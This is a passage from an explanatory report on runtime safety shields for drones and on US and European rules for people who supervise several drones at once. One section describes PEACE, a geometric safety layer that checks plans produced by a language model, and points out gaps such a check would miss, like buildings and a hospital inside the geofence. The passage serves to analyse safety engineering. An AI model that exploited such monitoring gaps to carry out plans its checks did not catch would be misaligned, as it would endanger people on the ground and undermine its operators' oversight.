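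Sometimes a command is unsafe because of several rules in combination. Suppose a low battery leaves five steps to get home after the next waypoint. From there, the aircraft can fly home in four steps, with three of them in the restricted zone, or go around the zone in seven, so it must break either the zone rule or the battery rule. The unsafe core contains those two rules and the connected-waypoints rule, without which the aircraft could jump straight home. A message naming only the battery would not explain to the operator why the aircraft can't take the four-step route.

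A waypoint can also have more than one core. If it is both unconnected and inside a zone that the aircraft has to leave, either rule alone blocks it. An operator who sees only "not connected" might fly to a connected location and find the waypoint still blocked.

The explanation can also include a countertrace, which is a sequence of events after which the aircraft must break a rule, whatever the operator does. In the earlier example of a location eight steps from the first ground sensor, the countertrace could be a single report from that sensor. An operator who knows that the sensor is switched off could see that the danger is not real. A countertrace does not always exist, because the dangerous events may depend on the operator's next moves. Finding one can also take a lot of computing. Könighofer and colleagues propose a quicker approximate search and a graph of the possible outcomes.

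### Synthesis times

Könighofer and colleagues report that their explanatory preemptive shields took between 0.01 and 12.48 seconds to compute. The 2016 admissible shields took much longer for the same rules and map.

| Rules | States in the automaton | Admissible shield | Explanatory preemptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected waypoints | 16 | 12 s | 0.01 s |
| Connected waypoints, communication, restricted zone, adversary's path | 23 | 28 s | 0.92 s |
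| Connected waypoints, communication, restricted zone, first ground sensor | 100 | 307 s | 12.48 s |
| Connected waypoints, low battery | 115 | 690 s | 1.6 s |

Part of the difference comes from a faster computer, but a preemptive shield also has less to compute because it never has to recover from a mismatch with a planner.

Software computes a shield before the flight, so even 690 seconds may be acceptable. That would be a long wait if authorities closed some airspace during the flight and the software had to add the new rule to the shield.

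Könighofer and colleagues write that they used all six rules, but the largest combinations in their results have only four. Combining all six could be much harder, because the two sensor rules and the battery rule each need a countdown. Countdowns of seven, seven and ten steps can combine in up to 8 × 8 × 11 = 704 ways at each location, although many of those combinations may be impossible or already unsafe.

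Generating explanations adds computation, because the software needs a separate shield for every non-empty subset of the rules to find the unsafe cores. The reported times include computing these shields. Four rules have 15 such subsets, six have 63, and 20 have more than a million, so a practical system with many rules would need a way to avoid computing a shield for each one.

### Rules and dangers the shield leaves out

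A shield enforces only the rules someone has given it, and people are poor at noticing what a set of rules still permits. A shield that uses the planner's outdated map would also miss the recently closed airspace in the earlier example. A shield with its own source of airspace data would be more likely to catch the omission.

The rules may also describe the aircraft too simply. A parked car a metre from a wall is in no danger, but a fast one is about to crash. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) uses this comparison to show why rules about position are not enough. If p is the position at each step, speed and acceleration are:

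v = pₜ − pₜ₋₁

a = pₜ − 2pₜ₋₁ + pₜ₋₂

A shield needs the last two positions to enforce a speed limit and the last three to limit acceleration. If an aircraft can be in 100 places, there are up to a million (100³) histories of three positions. The paper reduces the work by solving the rules for position first, then speed, then acceleration, and discarding histories that fail at one stage before starting the next. The aircraft that overshot its waypoint in the earlier example needs this kind of protection.

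Real aircraft also move continuously rather than from one numbered location to the next. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how to verify in advance that a shield can always find a safe action when movement is continuous. In a navigation problem, its shields kept a learned program safe without lowering its success rate. This result is encouraging, but it does not show that a shield would interfere as little with an operator's mission.

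### When safety gets in the way of the mission

A shield can enforce every safety rule and still prevent the aircraft from doing its job. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a program that allocates two resources. It responds to every request by granting both at once, which the safety rule forbids. If the shield always corrects this by granting only the second resource, it enforces the rule but makes the first permanently unavailable.

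The same could happen with two aircraft that share a charging pad. If the planner keeps sending both to the pad and the shield always lets the second one land, the first never charges.

A liveness-preserving shield would have to let both aircraft charge eventually if the planner would have done so without the shield. To build one, the software adds a condition to the game that the corrected commands must satisfy the liveness properties whenever the original commands do.

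The guarantee sets no time limit. An operator who wants to watch location 12 could require the aircraft to keep returning there, but returning once a day would satisfy that requirement. An operator who needs regular pictures has to set a maximum interval between visits, which is a safety property.

Könighofer and colleagues' shields preserve liveness but do not enforce it. A liveness property never definitely fails, so a shield that intervenes only when failure is unavoidable would never act on one. *Follow the STARs* (2025) presents shields for learned programs that enforce both liveness and safety. Such a shield has to push the program towards its goal before failure is unavoidable, which is earlier than Könighofer and colleagues' definition allows.

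Some missions need an exception to the safety rule, for example when an operator has permission to enter a restricted zone or wants to keep watching an injured person there. The drone manufacturer DJI faced this problem with its geofencing, which used GPS to compare a drone's position with a map of no-fly zones. According to Fortune (2015), an update added temporary restrictions, such as those over forest fires, and let users with verified accounts unlock some blocked zones. This allowed legitimate flights, but users who wrongly believed they had permission could also remove the protection.

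DJI later stopped most of this blocking. From 13 January 2025, its apps in the United States showed the former no-fly zones as warning zones, a change DJI (2025) described as "placing control back in the hands of the drone operators". The company had made a similar change in Europe the year before. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* reports that DJI had introduced the blocking voluntarily in 2013, and that operators are now solely responsible for staying out of these zones.

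DJI defended the change by saying that the system had always been an educational tool, not an enforcement one. That is hard to reconcile with its 2015 statement that drones would not, by default, enter certain locations. The change shows that a manufacturer can remove a working block for reasons unrelated to its technical reliability, but it does not show whether blocking had prevented more harm than it caused. DJI's geofence was also simpler than a synthesised shield.

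### Corrections that confuse the operator

Könighofer and colleagues ran their explanatory shield in AMASE, a flight simulator for unmanned aircraft, but report no trial with operators. Their case study therefore shows that software can produce the explanations, but not whether a busy operator would read or understand them.

Later work suggests that the problem remains. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025) write that people often find a shield's decisions hard to interpret because software generates them automatically. Bettina Könighofer co-wrote both that paper and the 2017 one. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), which describes a tool for building shields, leaves explaining why a state is unsafe to future work, though mainly to help developers debug their models.

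Minimum deviation may make corrections harder to follow. A shield that waits until the last safe moment leaves the operator in charge for as long as possible, then changes the command abruptly. *Safety with Agency* (2025) criticises a similar design in cars. It describes a simulator study with 83 drivers, which it presents as the first systematic investigation of how people interact with safety filters. The study compared unassisted driving with two filters. One intervened only at the boundary of the safe region and ignored what the driver was trying to do, while the other accounted for the driver's input and intervened more smoothly.

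A racing driver immediately feels a correction through the car's movement, but an operator with five aircraft may not notice until minutes later that one has gone to location 15. Smoother corrections alone would therefore not solve the problem. The display would also have to show that the shield had changed the operator's command. The preemptive shield avoids this surprise because the aircraft always goes where the operator sends it.

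### Commands as requests

*A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2026) treats an operator's command as a request that the aircraft may carry out only in part. The operator uses voice, gesture or a button to ask for a small movement, such as flying up to one metre to the right. Software interprets the request, plans the movement and checks it against limits on terrain clearance, distance from other aircraft, speed and position. It also blocks the movement if its interpretation of the request is too uncertain or its information about nearby aircraft is too old.

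If the movement is unsafe, the software shortens it along the same path until it is safe, or rejects it if no length is safe. A shortened movement still goes in the direction the operator wanted, so it may be less confusing than a detour to another waypoint. The software keeps checking during the movement and can make the aircraft stop and hover.

Hovering is not always safe. In the loiter example, staying put breaks the rule, and at Docklands the drones that received an order to hold position sank into the harbour. Nelson and colleagues also check one movement at a time, which, unlike a shield based on a winning region, does not show that the aircraft will still have a safe move afterwards.

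The position limit has a similar gap. It keeps each movement within a set distance of an anchor point, such as five metres, but the anchor moves after every command. Twenty commands of one metre each could take the aircraft 20 metres away unless another limit stopped it.

The model pairs one operator with one aircraft, so it does not cover supervising several. Nelson and colleagues built their prototype by hand from written requirements and tested it in a laboratory with a simple simulated drone. They leave automatic synthesis and field tests, including tests of the effects of wind and GPS errors, to later work.

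### PEACE

*PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) applies a separate check to plans from a language model. The operator types an instruction such as "Take off to 5 meters then move forward 3 meters", and the language model turns it into a list of actions. Other software carries these out in order, while a safety layer checks every motion command against an altitude band and a geofence around the take-off point. The check uses only geometry, so engineers can verify it without understanding the language model.

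If an action would cross the geofence, the safety layer stops it and reports the failure. The language model can then try a limited number of times to make a new plan, using the aircraft's current position. This avoids the ongoing mismatch in the loiter example, where the planner received no report that the aircraft had gone to 15. But the new plan may fail too, and Uysal and colleagues note that such stops can end the mission.

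The safety layer treats altitude differently. It replaces a target outside the band with the nearest permitted altitude, although the paper also mentions rejecting actions that would breach the altitude limit. Replacing the target can bring the mismatch back. Suppose the limit is 20 metres and the plan is to climb to 30 metres and then fly over a 25-metre building. The safety layer reduces the climb to 20 metres, but the next action still sends the aircraft forward, towards the building's wall, and neither of the layer's two rules covers buildings.

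The geofence also has a gap, because it keeps the aircraft within a boundary around the take-off point but does not protect a hospital inside that boundary.

Uysal and colleagues tried 108 written instructions in simulation, including eight in a safety-violation category. They describe recurring failures but ran no quantitative benchmark, so they give no estimate of how often the safety layer stopped an unsafe action or needlessly ended a mission.

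## What regulators require of a person supervising several aircraft

In the United States, one pilot may fly only one small drone at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waives the limit. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules that would let one person supervise many drones, but it did not propose the same maximum number for every operator. As of 3 December 2026, the FAA had not published the final rules.

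### One pilot, one aircraft

Part 107, the American rules for small drones, forbids anyone to handle the controls, act as pilot in command or serve as visual observer for more than one unmanned aircraft at the same time, according to the text reproduced in Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*. When the FAA wrote the rule in 2016, it reasoned that flying a small drone takes concentration, but it allowed for waivers if applicants showed that their operation would be safe.

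Applicants make that case for a particular operation. Rupprecht Law's *Sample 107.35 Waiver Application* reproduces an example that the FAA wrote, which lists four octocopters of the same model. Rupprecht Law warns that the example addresses the hazards of one scenario and is unsuitable for others.

Some waivers are much broader. In 2019 the FAA gave one to AiRXOS, a company owned by GE Aviation. Earlier waivers had covered one type of aircraft at one location, but this one covered any small drone anywhere in the country that Part 107 allows, if the aircraft and site met an FAA-approved checklist (AviTrader's *AiRXOS receives nationwide approval for multiple unmanned aircraft operations* (2019)).

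Drone light shows need the same waiver, which allowed one pilot in Orlando to be in charge of 500 drones. That number is a poor guide to other work because the drones in a show all start and finish together. A delivery company's drones leave at different times for different addresses, and each can have its own problems.

### The roles in Part 108

The FAA (2025) describes its proposed Part 108 as performance-based rules for low-altitude flights beyond visual line of sight. Such rules set a required result and let companies choose how to achieve it. The FAA now relies mostly on waivers and exemptions for these flights. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* gives the example of a pipeline company that needs 20 waivers to continue its inspections.

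In Part 108, the "operator" is whoever is responsible for the drones, usually a company. The operator would have to appoint an operations supervisor, who would have final authority over the safety of all its flights, and flight coordinators, who would oversee individual aircraft in flight. Neither would need a pilot's certificate, according to the NAAA, an association of agricultural pilots. The operator would have to make sure they were qualified.

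Under the FAA's proposed Part 108 rule, flight coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems instead of controlling the aircraft directly (DLA Piper, *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule*, 2025). Humphrey and colleagues worried about this arrangement in 2016, and the proposal would make it the normal way to fly a commercial drone out of sight. The proposal's term for the limited controls is "simplified user interaction". Aircraft flown this way would have to stay stable by themselves, even in bad weather or after equipment failed.

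The FAA explains the proposal by saying that "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease" as drones become more autonomous (quoted in DroneXL, 2025). That fairly describes the flying, but it is less clear that the person's responsibility for noticing a bad plan also decreases.

### Who would set the number of aircraft

*The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) reports that the proposed rule would bar a company from giving a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. Manufacturers would also have to publish a ratio of aircraft to coordinators in each model's manual. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reports that the FAA would evaluate, case by case, proposals to fly several drones.

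The proposal sets fixed limits on how many aircraft a company may have active under one permit, and these are easy to mistake for limits per person. Pilot Institute lists them as follows.

| Type of permit | Maximum number of aircraft |
|---|---|
| Package delivery | 100 |
| Demonstrations | 50 |
| Aerial surveying | 25 |
| Civic interest, such as emergency response | 25 |
| Agriculture | 10 |
| Training | 10 |
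| Recreation | 1 |

Companies with riskier operations would need a certificate instead of a permit, and would often have no limit on fleet size. Even a permit holder with 100 delivery drones could employ one coordinator or ten, depending on the manufacturer's ratio of aircraft to coordinators and what the company could show to be safe.

A ratio for each model doesn't account for the very different jobs the same model can do. In ASSURE's computer simulations, a supervisor could watch up to 100 delivery drones but was often overloaded by four at a wildfire. If a manufacturer tested a drone on deliveries and published a ratio of 1 to 30, a fire service that bought the drone could not safely rely on that figure. Safety would then depend on the operating company's own duty to assign a coordinator no more aircraft than they can manage.

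The words "and emergency" could matter more than any published ratio. Suppose one coordinator has 20 drones. Each needs help once a week, and each problem takes five minutes to solve. If the problems occur independently and at any hour of the week, the chance that another of the drones needs help during those five minutes is:

19 × 5 / (7 × 24 × 60) ≈ 0.009, or about 1%

On these figures the coordinator could manage far more than 20 drones. But if a thunderstorm arrives and the coordinator has to land 20 drones one at a time, at 30 seconds each, the last one waits nine and a half minutes for its turn. A single command to land the whole fleet would remove the wait, as long as every drone had a safe place to land. The safe number of drones therefore depends heavily on events that affect all of them at once, and a manufacturer that tests one fault at a time would not find that number.

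### Training and hours

A coordinator would need at least five hours of supervised experience with the make and model, and five hours on it in the previous 12 months to stay current. Nilsson's summary of the training includes regulations, speed and altitude limits, required equipment, and flights over people or in controlled airspace. It does not mention how the planner chooses routes or when it changes its behaviour, which an operator needs to know to predict what the planner will do.

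Counting hours by model could also miss software changes. A coordinator could have five recent hours on a model and still, like the Docklands crew, not know what the latest update had added to the screen.

Staff could work at most 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, and would need ten consecutive hours of rest in every 24 hours and at least one day off a week. Recreational flyers would be exempt from these limits and from the experience requirement, but they could fly only one aircraft.

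The limits on hours should help with fatigue from long shifts and too little sleep, but they do much less to prevent the passive fatigue and fading vigilance that can set in during a single quiet session. Pilot Institute's account mentions no limit on how long a coordinator may watch the screen without a break.

### What the software would have to check

The proposed Part 108 would also require software to check the plans for flights within a mile of a group of 25 or more people. A company would share each flight's "operational intent", meaning the blocks of airspace it will use and when. Strategic conflict detection then checks for overlaps. If one drone has reserved the air above a bridge from 14:00 to 14:05 and another has reserved part of it from 14:03, one of the plans has to change.

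This deals with one important safety property, keeping drones apart, without relying on a coordinator to notice that two flight paths cross on a map. But two drones can stay well apart while both fly through a hospital's no-fly zone that nobody has entered into the system.

The proposal also defines conformance monitoring, which checks whether an aircraft is following its declared plan. Like the route alert that Porat and colleagues tested, it would not catch a bad plan that the aircraft follows exactly.

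An FAA official would provide another check, because companies would need the agency's approval for each area where they fly. The official might notice the hospital when reviewing the area, but the approval would come long before most flights, so it would not help with airspace that closes on the day of a flight.

### The delayed final rule

Congress gave the FAA 16 months from the proposal, until 7 December 2026, to issue a final rule. The White House office that reviews regulations had been examining the text since 10 July, according to AVweb.

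The final rule will probably resemble the proposal. "What's been out in the public is very much what's coming," Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, told an industry event in July (FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*). He said the delay was partly due to the department's worry about tying the rule to technology that might soon be out of date.

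The FAA reopened the comment period in January 2026 and asked about right of way and the devices that aircraft use to broadcast their position (FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*). If the final text differs from the proposal, those provisions are more likely to have changed than the ones on flight coordinators.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union and Britain rely more on approving individual operations. A company that wants to fly beyond visual line of sight usually applies to the national authority with a risk assessment, often using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which rates the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft. The company has to provide stronger evidence for riskier operations, including evidence that its crew are fit for duty and that its control station suits the people who use it.

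SORA sets no standard ratio of aircraft to people. A company that wants one person to supervise ten drones has to justify that for its own operation, much as an American applicant does for a Part 107 waiver. The main difference between SORA and the proposed American rule, Part 108, is that Part 108 would give the manufacturer a formal role in setting the number.

Neither approach has produced detailed rules about the person supervising the aircraft. In *A Global Patchwork*, Ley and Carnaroli (2026) call the regulation of human factors in unmanned aviation "nascent" and write that authorities have put far more effort into airspace, identification and vehicle certification.

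### A fixed ratio or proof that the system is safe

A fixed ratio of drones to coordinators would be easy to enforce, because an inspector could count both. It would also stop a company from gradually giving each coordinator more drones when business was good. But a ratio low enough for a wildfire would make most delivery services uneconomic, and one that suited deliveries would be dangerous there. A fixed ratio also wouldn't let a company with a better planner or display assign more drones to each coordinator.

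Regulators can instead have the company or manufacturer show that the whole system is safe with a given number of aircraft. An Anzen Unmanned report published by the FAA describes one way to do this, which is to work out a ratio of aircraft to crew by analysing the crew's tasks, then test it in simulation and in flight. This fits the research better, since the number of aircraft a person can supervise depends on the job and the automation. But whoever runs the tests usually profits from a high ratio, and dangerous errors may be too rare to appear in a few hundred test flights.

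Researchers also disagree about how much the number of aircraft matters. A NASA working group has discussed multi-aircraft control since at least 2021, according to a survey of foreign rules by the Japanese research agency NEDO (2025). The group's July 2025 agenda included the "effects (or lack thereof)" of the number of aircraft on workload and situation awareness (NASA). One of the group's new subgroups deals with interventions and exceptions, which is sensible if a few difficult events take more of a coordinator's attention than many uneventful flights.

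Drone companies want flexibility, but they also want to know in advance what the FAA will accept. Keller Cliffton, who runs the delivery company Zipline, said at the July event that investors need certainty about the rules. A coalition that included the Drone Service Providers Alliance objected to area-by-area approval, which it called "another waiver system", and asked for objective criteria that companies could apply themselves. The same objection would apply to approving aircraft-to-supervisor ratios one at a time. A published formula would meet it, but Crandall and Cummings found that the usual fan-out formulas do not reliably predict the best number of aircraft per supervisor.

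*Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis by the industry association AUVSI, supports the two new roles because they make clear who is accountable. Making the company responsible could also improve investigations. At Docklands, it was up to the company to fix several of the contributing factors.

Critics would rather keep a certified pilot. One proposal in DroneXL (2025) would add a rating to the existing Part 107 certificate, with a test of 40 to 60 questions and renewal every two years. Other companies and drone pilots told the FAA that the simplified controls would remove the "safety backstop" of human intervention. Their objection is reasonable when one person is watching one aircraft, but a coordinator with 20 drones who takes over one by hand has to leave the other 19 unattended, and may be out of practice. Still, a coordinator who sees a drone descending towards a funeral needs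 some quick way to send it elsewhere, even if that is only a button.

Pilots of crewed aircraft worry mostly about collisions. Groups including the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association and the Air Line Pilots Association fear the proposal would increase the risk to their members, Daleo reports for FLYING. Away from airports and the busiest areas, a helicopter that does not broadcast its position would have to give way to a drone. The drone might not detect the helicopter, and then the coordinator would get no warning. Assigning fewer drones to each coordinator would do little about this, because even a coordinator with one drone would not see the helicopter on the screen.

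### What the new records could show

FAA web pages list studies from 1997 to 2021 on crews and staffing for unmanned aircraft. The proposal's limits on hours and on aircraft per coordinator address fatigue and workload, two of the three causes that Humphrey and colleagues named. The summaries by Nilsson and Pilot Institute do not describe any test of whether coordinators can predict what the planner will do or reject a bad plan. Participants in the experiments on mental models and automation bias had the most trouble with these two tasks.

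Part 108 could eventually provide better evidence. Companies would have to send the FAA monthly flight totals and report safety events, and manufacturers would have to keep flight data for at least two years. The totals would supply the number of flights, which accident surveys have lacked. They would not show how many unsafe plans coordinators approved without consequences, unless companies also had to record every plan that software or a colleague stopped.
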